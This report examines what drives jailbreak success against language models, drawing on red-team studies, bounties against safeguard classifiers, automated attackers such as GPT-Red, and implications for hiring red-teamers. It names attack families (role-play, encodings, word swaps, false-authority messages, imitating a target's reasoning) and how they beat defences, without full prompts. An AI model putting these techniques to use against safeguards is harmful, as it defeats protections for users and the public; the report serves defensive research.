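Adjusting an attack to its target also produces new attack knowledge. When Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model against a defence called Data Sentinel, the model's first attempts were simple and failed. Midway through training, a few attempts partly worked, and the model quickly refined them into an attack that exploited details of that defence.

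### Choosing among 67 stored techniques

A large test in July 2026 came closer to the fairer comparison, with many stored attacks and no adapting to the target. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online communities. They rewrote most of them because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known prompts. They then combined the techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 of them at random. One experienced red-teamer designed the other 500 from past experience of what tends to work.

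Timm and colleagues called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as biology or hacking.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert designed each attack without first seeing a response from the target, so this tests the ability to choose techniques rather than adapt them to the target's responses. Against the two weaker models, good choices made an attack 12 to 26 times as likely to be universal. The expert mostly left out techniques that made little difference or made attacks less effective. The expert's attacks and the random attacks also did best against the same models and in the same fields (correlation .93), so the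 expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently rather than found different ones.

The expert's experience produced no universal jailbreaks against the two stronger models. Rewording the techniques didn't work either, which suggests that the developers had protected these models against whole families of attack, not just famous prompts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either model in this way would cost more than $14,000, if one exists, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5.

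Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, though they note that these can be particularly effective against the most robust targets. They also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, in their test, although experts had broken that model's safeguards in six hours a few weeks before.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

Those experts work for UK AISI. In its earlier pair of tests, the time needed for a universal jailbreak rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours. Both tests used requests about biological misuse, and the two jailbreaks were about equally effective.

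Only the second jailbreak was new, so the 40-fold rise compares the effort of looking up an attack with the effort of developing one. The figure also comes from only two models, and UK AISI found large differences between models released at about the same time.

More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In a public contest, a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. UK AISI attributes the improvement in robustness mostly to the effort that developers put into safeguards, which went to some subjects more than others. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that attacks took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Since the attackers were experts in both cases, a lack of skill can't explain the difference.

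The Decoder reports that in 2026 the institute still needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not confirm how well the final version worked. Those updates may explain why the stored attacks failed on GPT-5.5 a few weeks later. The six-hour figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier seven hours, because this test used hacking requests instead of biology requests.

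A count of expert hours can also leave out a large number of automated attempts. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts from the UK AI Security Institute attacking a chatbot that refused their requests. They used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and eventually it complied. In February 2026 the institute had announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Designing such a tool takes skill, but making repeated attempts with it takes very little effort.

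### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that check what users send and what the model replies. For its first bounty, Anthropic invited 405 outsiders to attack this defence, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

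The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, though it could be from about 3,200 to 7,400. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained a universal jailbreak. Even when the researchers combined all of each person's reports, nobody got fully detailed answers to more than six of the ten questions.

None of the successful reports used the well-known universal jailbreaks that worked on unprotected models. The people who wrote the best reports had adapted to the contest's weakest part, the grader, and mostly exploited its scoring. They reworded harmful questions until the questions looked innocent, or got very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected details.

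The defence had an unfair advantage, since this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a more practical version. Its web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours over seven days trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

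Participants learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Both conditions suit adaptive attackers, who need feedback and a fixed target. The most successful strategies included role-play, encodings and replacing suspicious words with harmless ones. All of these were familiar by 2025, so here too people seem to have succeeded by adapting existing techniques.

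At least one of the four was probably an experienced red-teamer. Valen Tagliabue, the first to answer all eight questions, shares a name with a co-author of the paper on the 2023 HackAPrompt contest. If this is the same person, their ability lasted through two years of changes in models and defences, but it could have been skill, knowledge or both.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on later bounties against four versions of the system. It counts a flaw as high-risk if one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

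| System | Queries | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Reported time to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
| Classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

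The trend is encouraging for defenders, but the numbers are small. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, and even at that rate there would be one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments partway through the series.

The attackers had probably gained experience in the meantime. In May 2025 Anthropic moved participants from one invitation-only bounty to a new one on Claude Opus 4. People who had learned the weaknesses of one system may therefore have gone on to attack the next, where some of what they knew no longer applied. Cunningham and colleagues had studied the attacks on the earlier design, found two general ways around it, and redesigned the classifier to block both.

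Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is some of the best evidence here that the attacker's ability still matters against a strong defence. The evidence would be stronger if Cunningham and colleagues had reported how many hours the experts spent and what they already knew.

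An attack that gets past a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that split up a request and disguised the answer. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. An attacker would need subject expertise to notice how many of the answers were wrong.

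### Worthless knowledge or harder targets?

Jailbreaks take more effort than they used to, and there are two possible explanations. Developers may have made old attack knowledge useless, so that attackers have to learn new attacks but need no more skill than before. Or they may have made models harder for everyone to attack, which raises the skill required.

The model from the start of this report shows why these are easy to confuse. Suppose a veteran and a newcomer both have general skill of 2, the veteran also has attack knowledge of 3, and the target has a difficulty of 4.

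| Situation | Veteran's chance per attempt | Newcomer's chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 73% | 12% |
| Old knowledge becomes worthless | 12% | 12% |
| Difficulty rises from 4 to 7 | 12% | 0.7% |

The veteran's results fall by the same amount in both cases, so only the results of the newcomer, who never relied on the old attacks, can show whether the target itself has become harder.

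The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke mostly fit the first explanation. They made certain fixed attacks nearly useless, but a program that started from familiar ideas usually found a working version in fewer than 100 queries. The defences therefore made stored wording less useful without making the targets much harder for an attacker who could adapt.

Harder targets are a better explanation for the results on Anthropic's classifiers and the strongest models of 2026. Random combinations of techniques, which didn't depend on anyone's experience of what worked, failed on Claude Fable 5 as completely as the expert's did. In the bounties, hundreds of people were free to try anything, and in thousands of hours they found very few universal jailbreaks. Not all of them lacked knowledge, since many were experienced and Anthropic had told participants in the first bounty how the system was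 built.

Harder targets don't necessarily require more skill, because more attempts may be enough. The effort required may also fall again as soon as someone writes the new jailbreak down. UK AISI expects a novice would take far longer than its expert to develop a similar attack, but a novice given the finished jailbreak might be able to use it within minutes, until the developer fixed the flaw.

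Developers are now trying to find such attacks first. OpenAI says it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. If language models behave like the programs Böhme and Falk tested, an attacker who repeats the same kind of search will need far more computing power to find anything OpenAI missed, though a different search method could need much less.

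## What automated attackers show

Automated attackers also help explain why attacks succeed, because researchers can control an AI model much more closely than they can control a person. They can give several models the same target, instructions and number of attempts, rerun each from the beginning, and change a single condition between runs. People are harder to compare with one another or with a program, as Nasr and colleagues found in their contest.

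A model's existing knowledge is harder to control, because most models learned about many attacks in training and researchers can't easily remove that knowledge.

### General capability and attack success

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of 22 attacker models with 29 target models. Many models refuse to write attacks, so the researchers first trained the attackers not to refuse. For each pair, they tried up to four published methods that imitate how people attack, with about 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. They kept the result of the best method.

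The measure of general capability was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from physics to law. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. Targets with higher scores were usually harder to break.

For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models:

*gap = log-odds of the attacker's exam score − log-odds of the target's exam score*

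*log-odds of attack success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79*

The two numbers in the second formula describe the median target. The table applies them to an attacker that scores 62%, the same score as the best attacker in the study.

| Target's exam score | 40% | 62% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted attack success rate | 68% | 31% | 9% | 2% |

Success follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the gap. It stays near zero while the attacker is far behind, climbs quickly as the attacker catches up, and levels off once the attacker is well ahead.

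Safeguards can make a target harder to attack than its capability alone would suggest. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted, probably because of how their developer had trained them. UK AISI likewise found that models' scientific knowledge accounted for little of the variation in their robustness. The evidence linking capability to attack success is therefore stronger for the attacker's capability than for the target's.

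Attackers' multiple-choice exam scores in social sciences such as psychology predicted their success better than their scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers may rely on psychological insight and persuasion. But the exam doesn't measure persuasion, and all the correlations were high because a model that does well in one subject usually does well in the others.

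Judging answers well mattered less than writing good attacks. One study paired two fixed attackers with different AI judges, which scored the target's answers during the attack. Changing the judge made almost no difference to the success rate when all 25 attempts counted, but better judges raised it when only the judge's top-ranked attempt counted.

### Treating a person as one exam score

Panfilov and colleagues also use their curve to forecast how well people will do against future models. They represent a human red-teamer by a fixed exam score of 89.8%. By their median formula, this person would succeed on 31% of requests against a model with the same score, and on 11% against a model that scored 95%.

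The forecast assumes that exam scores predict success for people in the same way as they do for models. Few people would score 89.8% on an exam that includes chemistry, law and philosophy. The artist and the inventory worker whom Inie and colleagues interviewed probably wouldn't, but they could still break models.

As Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge, a person who finds a good attack will also try it on the next request, whereas the AI attackers started afresh on every request. The AI attackers also stopped after about 25 attempts, while UK AISI's expert worked on one model for more than seven hours.

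Practice is also a problem for the forecast, because it can improve an attacker far more than a higher exam score would suggest. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) compares the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 as attackers against GPT-4.1, before and after training in how to attack.

| Attacker | Success with a single message | Success in a conversation |
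|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, no attack training | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| Larger model, no attack training | 33.0% | 60.0% |
| Smaller model, trained to attack | 69.5% | 84.5% |
| Larger model, trained to attack | 79.5% | 91.0% |

The smaller model with attack training easily beat the larger one without it. Size still helped, especially in conversations, but training helped more. Similarly, a practised red-teamer could do better than a more knowledgeable novice, and exam scores would not predict this.

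*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that old attacks from Gray Swan's injection contest succeed less than 1% of the time when replayed on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. This looks like the decline that Panfilov and colleagues predicted, but the people who wrote those attacks might do much better if they tried again on the new models.

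### How GPT-Red learned to attack

The largest published attempt to train an attacker is GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026. OpenAI started with GPT-5.5 and trained it further through *self-play*, in which an attacker and several defenders learn at the same time. This training used about as much computing power as the same stage of training for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models.

In a typical round, a defender works on an ordinary task, such as searching the web. The attacker has a harmful goal, such as getting the defender to leak private data, and can rewrite one piece of the material the defender reads. It tries a draft on the defender, revises it based on the response, and tries again before submitting a final version.

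Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. The attacker earns a reward if the defender does the harmful thing, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely in both models, so the attacker has to find a new attack whenever the defender learns to block an old one.

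In early runs with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI then added defenders that were strong against different attacks, which rewarded the attacker for finding each defender's weakness. After one early run with nine defenders, the researchers tested the attacks that had worked on each defender against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so the attacker wasn't just reusing one universal template.

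The attacker may have learned how to probe an unfamiliar model, which would be a general skill, or it may have learned nine sets of weaknesses, one for each defender, which would be attack knowledge. Testing it against new defenders would be a better way to tell. OpenAI found that attackers trained against fixed defenders did worse on new ones than attackers whose defenders learned alongside them, so the training method seems to affect how well an attacker's ability transfers.

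### GPT-Red compared with people and with GPT-5.5

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. OpenAI removed the human attacks and had its own models write new ones. The target was GPT-5.1.

- GPT-5.5, without GPT-Red's extra training, succeeded about as often as the human attacks did on average. It wrote a single attack and couldn't try it on the target first.
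- GPT-5.5 did considerably better when it could query the target and revise its attack.
- GPT-Red, which could also query the target, did best. It still beat GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of queries, so extra attempts don't explain all of its advantage.

Querying the target helps an attacker by letting it refine its attack as well as try more often. In a separate OpenAI experiment, an attacker given the same number of queries succeeded more often when it repeatedly revised one attack than when it made independent attempts, and the difference grew with the number of queries.

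Comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 also controls for differences in the text about attacks that models were originally trained on, which affect most comparisons between models. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5 and then received extra training. That training could still have taught it many specific attacks as well as better ways of finding them.

Another test used ten tasks that GPT-Red had not trained on, each of which involved getting a coding agent to leak data. The attackers could choose which task to try next and apply what they had learned from earlier ones. GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept making progress. A test of only easy tasks would not have shown the benefit of GPT-Red's training.

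GPT-Red also succeeded against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, taking orders and setting prices. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The setting was new, but GPT-Red used a familiar false-authority attack that made a message look as if it came from a trusted administrator.

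These results are good evidence that GPT-Red's ability carries over to new tasks. They are weaker evidence that it carries over to very different models, because all the targets OpenAI names are its own models, and GPT-Red had trained against several of them.

### Novelty and the human comparison

One family of attacks that GPT-Red found imitates the target's reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's text as its own. OpenAI considers this an independent discovery but notes that Ye and colleagues found it at around the same time. Entrants in the 2025 contest had also done well by imitating models' reasoning. As with differential cryptanalysis, the overlap may only mean that the attack was the obvious next idea.

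OpenAI says that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red hasn't considered. The contest scenarios couldn't test this well, because they specified in advance what the attacker could change and what it had to achieve. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes the same criticism of comparisons between automated and human red-teaming. An automated attacker may search a fixed set of harms and attack types better than people do, but its score can't show whether the set omits something important.

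The human result was also an average over many people's attacks, so it doesn't show how GPT-Red would compare with the best red-teamers.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to help train GPT-5.6, then replayed the human attacks from the 2025 contest against it. None of them worked. GPT-Red, which could write new attacks for the same kinds of scenario, still succeeded occasionally, though less than 4% of the time. An attacker with very different methods might succeed more often, because GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

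The training also protected against more than particular wordings. On a test of attacks that imitate the target's reasoning, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of the time and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. An attacker who knew only this kind of attack would have lost nearly all of their advantage.

### Manual and automated attempts by type of challenge

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared manual and automated attacks by members of the public. It analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website for practising attacks on AI systems. The 30 challenges included getting a chatbot to reveal a secret and tricking one that was connected to a database. The study counted anything from a simple script to a program that adjusted its attacks as automated.

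People who used automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Of those who used automation, people who relied on it alone succeeded 76.9% of the time, and people who combined it with manual work succeeded 63.1% of the time.

The advantage varied between challenges, as these four examples show.

| Challenge | Solved by hand | Solved with automation | Users who automated (approximate) |
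|---|---|---|---|
| puppeteer3 | 52% | 72% | 34 |
| whatistheflag4 | 47% | 71% | 14 |
| extractor | 33% | 27% | 17 |
| popcorn | 0% | 50% | 22 |

Mulla and colleagues say that automation did best on challenges that required a systematic search, while people sometimes did better on those that called for creative reasoning. In a challenge called popcorn, the chatbot had access to a database with a hidden table, and one automated session failed 613 times before it found a request that worked. In another challenge, a person succeeded on the 12th attempt by disguising the request as part of a game.

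Speed followed a different pattern from success. On whatistheflag4, which the researchers class as a systematic search, successful manual attackers took 3.9 minutes and automated ones took 25.8. People who see a quick solution have no reason to write a program, so the automated group may consist mostly of people who found the challenge hard.

These results are hard to interpret mainly because automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones only 8.0. The researchers also used the number of attempts to help decide which sessions were automated. People who can automate attacks may also be more experienced or more determined. The study shows that automation was correlated with success, but not that a program chose better attacks than a person would have.

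### Examples in the instructions

Feffer and colleagues avoided many of these differences by varying only the instructions. They rewrote the instructions from five real red-teaming exercises into 45 versions, covering three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. After they discarded faulty responses, 20,812 of the 22,500 attacks remained.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. If the examples caused this difference, a few lines of text raised the success rate by about half without changing the attacker's general ability. This would fit the attack-knowledge view, since an attacker can imitate a good example it couldn't have invented.

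The researchers did not assign examples at random, however. Some of the five original exercises had examples and others didn't, and the rewritten versions kept that difference. The exercises with examples may have had instructions that were better in other ways. A stronger test would add examples to half the copies of each instruction and leave the rest unchanged.

Good instructions and a capable attacker both seem to help. When Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model as the attacker, success rates rose overall and the main patterns stayed the same.

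### Have better attackers simply read more?

More capable models are usually better at both reasoning and recalling facts. They have often trained on more text, including research papers and forum posts about jailbreaks. The link that Panfilov and colleagues found between exam scores and attack success could therefore reflect general skill, attack knowledge or both. The link was stronger for social science exams, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, because wide reading also helps on a psychology exam.

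Kurakin and colleagues reduced the role of subject expertise by giving attackers harmless goals. In one of their 100 scenarios, a user asks an AI assistant to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make it record someone's blood pressure. Each attacker was a team of 16 agents that could share notes, and all the teams had the same list of strategies. The table shows how often the attackers succeeded within 150 queries.

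| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% |

Argon, the most capable attacker, did best against every target. It moved to promising strategies sooner and was better at rewording attacks to avoid suspicion. Kimi K3 is a capable model too, but every attacker broke it easily.

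The researchers also removed the list of strategies, which came from attacks on an older Gemini model. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, this cut the success rate of the weaker attacker, another copy of the same model, from 27% to 9%. Argon's rate barely changed, from 66% to 65%. Argon may have worked out good strategies itself, or it may have already learned them.

In another version, the attackers started with an empty list and added each successful strategy that wasn't already on it. The weaker attacker reached 39% and Argon reached 95%, each 30 percentage points higher than with no list. Fresh knowledge of the current target thus helped even the attacker that hadn't benefited from the old list.

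*Claudini* (2026) tests the effect of withholding knowledge in a more technical setting. AI agents wrote programs that use access to a model's internal calculations to attack it. Some agents started with 33 published methods and the results of each. Others started with only one basic method but could search the internet. The table shows the error of each agent's best program, where lower is better.

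| Agent | Started with 33 methods | Started with one method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 6.03 |

Having the library mattered more than which agent used it, since GPT-5.5 with the library did better than Opus without it. With the library, the agents made most of their progress by combining existing methods and adjusting settings, and they rarely had new ideas. The researchers suspect this was partly due to their setup.

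The agents still differed greatly when neither had the library. Opus found another published method online and used it, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the basic one. Knowing when to look for help, and what to do with it, is closer to general skill. But either agent's training data may have included descriptions of the missing methods.

### A test with withheld attack families

A cleaner experiment would remove an entire attack family, such as role-play, from the training text. Researchers could train two versions of a strong model that differ only in whether their training text covered role-play attacks. Both would get the same number of attempts against a target known to be weak against role-play but well protected against other families. A weaker model would attack the same target, with and without a written description of role-play attacks.

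The invented success rates below show how the results could separate the two explanations for the stronger model's lead.

| Attacker | If skill explains the lead | If reading explains the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model that has read about the family | 40% | 40% |
| Strong model that has not | 35% | 10% |
| Weak model that has not | 10% | 10% |
| Weak model given a description | 15% | 40% |

If the strong model leads because of skill, it will work out the attack family it hasn't read about, and the weak model will gain little from a description of that family. If it leads because of what it has read, it will lose most of its advantage on that family, and the description will let the weak model catch up. Real results would probably fall between these outcomes.

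The test should also separate finding an attack from reusing it. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) does this by letting an attacker learn from feedback during a discovery stage, then freezing the ideas it has found and allowing only one attack on each new case. An attacker might do well in the first stage because it explores skilfully, and in the second because it now has useful knowledge.

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a model that can write attacks for goals it has not seen before. Success on new goals alone would not show a general skill, because the model could be applying familiar attacks to them.

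Removing a family of attacks from the training text would be difficult and expensive. Role-play appears throughout ordinary fiction, so a model could learn it without reading anything about jailbreaks. Removing all fiction would change the model in many other ways and might make it worse at attacking for unrelated reasons.

Using an attack family discovered after the model finished training would take fewer resources. Researchers would need to keep the model offline and find a target still vulnerable to the new attacks. They could also build a target with an artificial weakness that nobody had described, although an invented weakness may be easier or harder to find than those in real models.

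## What each answer implies for staffing and automation

Developers have to hire red-teamers and buy computing power without knowing for certain why attackers succeed. Each of the four explanations would lead them to spend the money differently.

### What each explanation recommends

| Decision | General skill | Attack knowledge | Subject expertise | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to hire | People who do well on unfamiliar targets | Specialists in different attack families | Experts in the harm, paired with jailbreakers | Engineers who can run large searches |
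| How to test candidates | A trial on a new target | Ask which known attacks suit a given target | Have them grade answers of known danger | Have them build a search and measure its cost per flaw |
| Stable team or new people | Keep the best people | Bring in new people regularly | Change the experts as the harms change | Makes little difference |
| What to write down | How attackers reasoned, including when they failed | Attacks, and when each last worked | What makes an answer dangerous | Every attempt and its cost |
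| What to automate first | Routine retests, to free people's time | Replaying and varying stored attacks | Discarding obviously harmless answers | The search itself |

A trial for general skill has to give candidates enough attempts to be fair. In the example near the start, the generalist succeeds on 12% of attempts in a family that neither attacker has studied, and the collector succeeds on 2%. If candidates get 20 attempts and need one success, 92% of generalists will pass, but so will 33% of collectors. If they get 50 attempts and need three successes, 95% of generalists and 8% of collectors will pass. The employer also has to change the target regularly, or candidates will learn about it from earlier applicants. Reasoning and job-knowledge tests are cheaper, but they predict performance only moderately well in ordinary jobs.

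If attack knowledge matters most, the quality of the library matters too. *Agent Hacks Agents* compares what automated red-teamers keep for reuse, from single prompts to strategies and whole attack programs. Most of these records show what worked but not the conditions that made it work. The paper's own system stores explanations that later evidence can refute. For the bookshop chatbot, a weak entry would be a message that once got it to name the murderer. A better one would be "the chatbot discusses endings with anyone who seems to have finished the book". A colleague could test that claim in other ways, and it might still be useful after the developer blocks the original message.

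Sharing a library widely is risky because a leaked jailbreak can help attackers. Ahmad and colleagues recommend strictly controlling who sees such findings. They also expect that judging a model's answers will require more knowledge as models become more capable. A developer who relies on subject experts may therefore need increasingly senior ones, even if the number of answers to check stays the same.

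### Five testers or one stronger tester

Suppose a developer can hire either five testers who each have a 30% chance of finding a given flaw, or one stronger tester with a 50% chance. If the five work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so together they find it 83% of the time. If they all know the same attacks and look in the same places, they all find it or all miss it, so together they find it only 30% of the time. The stronger tester is therefore better than five testers with the same knowledge, but much worse than five independent ones.

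Real teams fall somewhere in between. One simple way to describe this is to suppose that the five act as one person on a share *c* of flaws and independently on the rest:

*chance that the team finds a flaw = c × 30% + (1 − c) × 83%*

| Share of flaws on which the five act as one | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the team finds a flaw | 83% | 70% | 57% | 43% | 30% |

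The five testers are the better choice as long as their overlap, *c*, is below about 62%. A team with more overlap can improve by replacing just one member. If five identical testers have a 30% chance, replacing one with an equally able person who works independently raises the team's chance to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. New bounty participants can therefore be more useful than another round with the previous winners.

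An employer could estimate the overlap by having testers search separately for 40 known flaws. Each would find about 12. Two independent testers would share 3.6 of their finds on average, two identical testers would share all 12, and a pair with a *c* of 50% would share 7.8. As in software, a high overlap could also mean that some flaws are easy for everyone, so it would help to have an outsider search for the same 40 before replacing anyone.

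Very hard flaws can also favour the stronger tester. If each of the five has a 1% chance of finding such a flaw, the group finds it about 5% of the time even when they work independently, so a single tester with a 10% chance would do better. A developer might therefore want a varied team for a new product with many weaknesses and an exceptional individual for a well-defended one.

The same choice arises with AI testers. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) compared several models that repeatedly attacked the same computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully broke in on 85% of runs. GPT-4o-mini did so on 56% but took 98 different routes in 100 runs. Gemini Flash-Lite would be better for confirming that a known flaw still exists, and GPT-4o-mini for finding as many ways in as possible. Both models are small and no longer current, but a developer could make the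 same comparison with newer ones.

### Whom organisations say they want

Job advertisements from 2026 show employers looking for quite different people:

- Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) requires experience of security testing and jailbreaking, a record of discovering new attacks, and a public body of work. It lists adaptability to threats outside the candidate's own expertise only as a preference.
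- The UK AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advertisement puts research on language models and publications first. Experience of red-teaming "against any kind of system" is an extra. The work includes designing automated attacks.
- OpenAI advertised for a biosafety specialist and listed experience of red-teaming models under "nice to have".
- Another OpenAI role, reposted in ScoutJobs' *Researcher, Automated Red Teaming at OpenAI*, calls for someone who can build large automated systems and think from an attacker's perspective, which is close to Schneier's security mindset.
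- The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, wanted a record in security research and enough understanding of AI to build on in the job.

The Turing Institute's approach assumes that people who can break ordinary software will learn to break AI systems. Judging by Inie and colleagues' interviews, they may take longer to learn than employers expect.

The advertisements differ partly because the jobs differ. A biosafety specialist judges answers that an engineer's program may have elicited, so OpenAI can value subject expertise in one role and automation in another. Advertisements also show what employers believe predicts success, and employers may be wrong. Requiring a record of new attacks may select for inventiveness, but it also selects for people who have had the time and access to make many attempts.

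Sharma and colleagues report that Anthropic chose many of the participants in its first classifier bounty through an application form, which asked about jailbreaking experience and included open-ended questions. Claude 3 Opus graded the answers for effort, skill and ethics on a five-point scale, and Anthropic admitted the highest scorers. This takes much less work than a trial on an unfamiliar target, but someone can write well about jailbreaking without being good at it. Comparing the scores with what each participant later found would show whether the form was a useful test.

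Many red-teamers are not employees. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes companies rewarding outside experts with credits for using their models, job opportunities or prestige, and increasingly giving the work to contractors overseas. These arrangements make it easy to bring in new people, but when a contract ends, the company loses whatever the contractor learned and didn't write down. The loss is modest if most of that was attack knowledge already in the library, and larger if the contractor had unusual general skill.

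### How organisations combine people and machines

When OpenAI picks outside testers, it considers their location and languages as well as their profession, according to Ahmad and colleagues. It asks them to note how they decided an answer was risky, which later judges can use in their own assessments. When testers found gaps in DALL-E 3's safeguards, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the testers' prompts. A classifier then checked whether the system refused or rewrote the bad requests.

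Microsoft's red team moved towards automation because it had too many products to test by hand. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRIT, a free toolkit that varies prompts, runs published attacks and scores the answers. But the team starts each project by asking what harm the product could do in use, then works backwards to possible attacks. When the target is a small model, it also skips attacks that rely on capabilities the model lacks. A library of known attacks therefore saves less time if nobody on the team understands the target.

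Microsoft's team found that AI judges worked well enough on simple questions, such as whether an answer contained hate speech, but it turned to subject experts for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. It also worked with psychologists and doctors on how chatbots should respond to people in distress. An ordinary user in distress can prompt a harmful answer by accident, so neither skill at jailbreaking nor a large number of attacks would help much in recognising it.

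Reflection used all four resources for its Beam model in 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the company bought 1,500 hours of red-teaming from two contractors and trained the model on failures from earlier rounds. Its internal testing used a list of 19 attack families to guide more than 2,000 additional attempts over 96 hours. In some areas of harm, automated attackers widened the search, and safety staff reviewed the violations they found.

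Reflection also had Gray Swan test Beam with an automated attacker called Shade. Shade's individual attempts at cyber misuse, influence operations, general harmful content and prompt injection rarely worked, but it succeeded in most scenarios when it kept searching. This favours spending on computing power. But Shade had been trained partly on techniques from Gray Swan's public contests. If automated attackers depend on new ideas from people, recurring contests remain useful even when machines make most of the attempts.

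These accounts describe what organisations do, which isn't necessarily what works best. A developer could learn more by giving two teams the same target and budget, but only one of them the list of 19 attack families. If the list helped only novices, experts might do better to spend their time on something other than the list.

### How much of the search should machines do?

In 2024 OpenAI wrote that automated attackers tended to repeat known attacks or invent new ones that didn't work, but by July 2026 it was calling existing red-teaming methods "not scalable" and had trained GPT-Red. The case for automating most of the search for attacks rests on GPT-Red's results and the volume of work. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) adds that manual testing is slow and inconsistent, though it too favours combining automation with human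 oversight. Automation also spares people from reading disturbing material all day.

Others accept that machines can make more attempts, but argue that people must still decide which harms to look for and whether an answer is dangerous. Feffer and colleagues point out that the instructions people write limit what an automated attacker can find. Bullwinkel and colleagues think only people can assess the full range of ways users might interact with a system.

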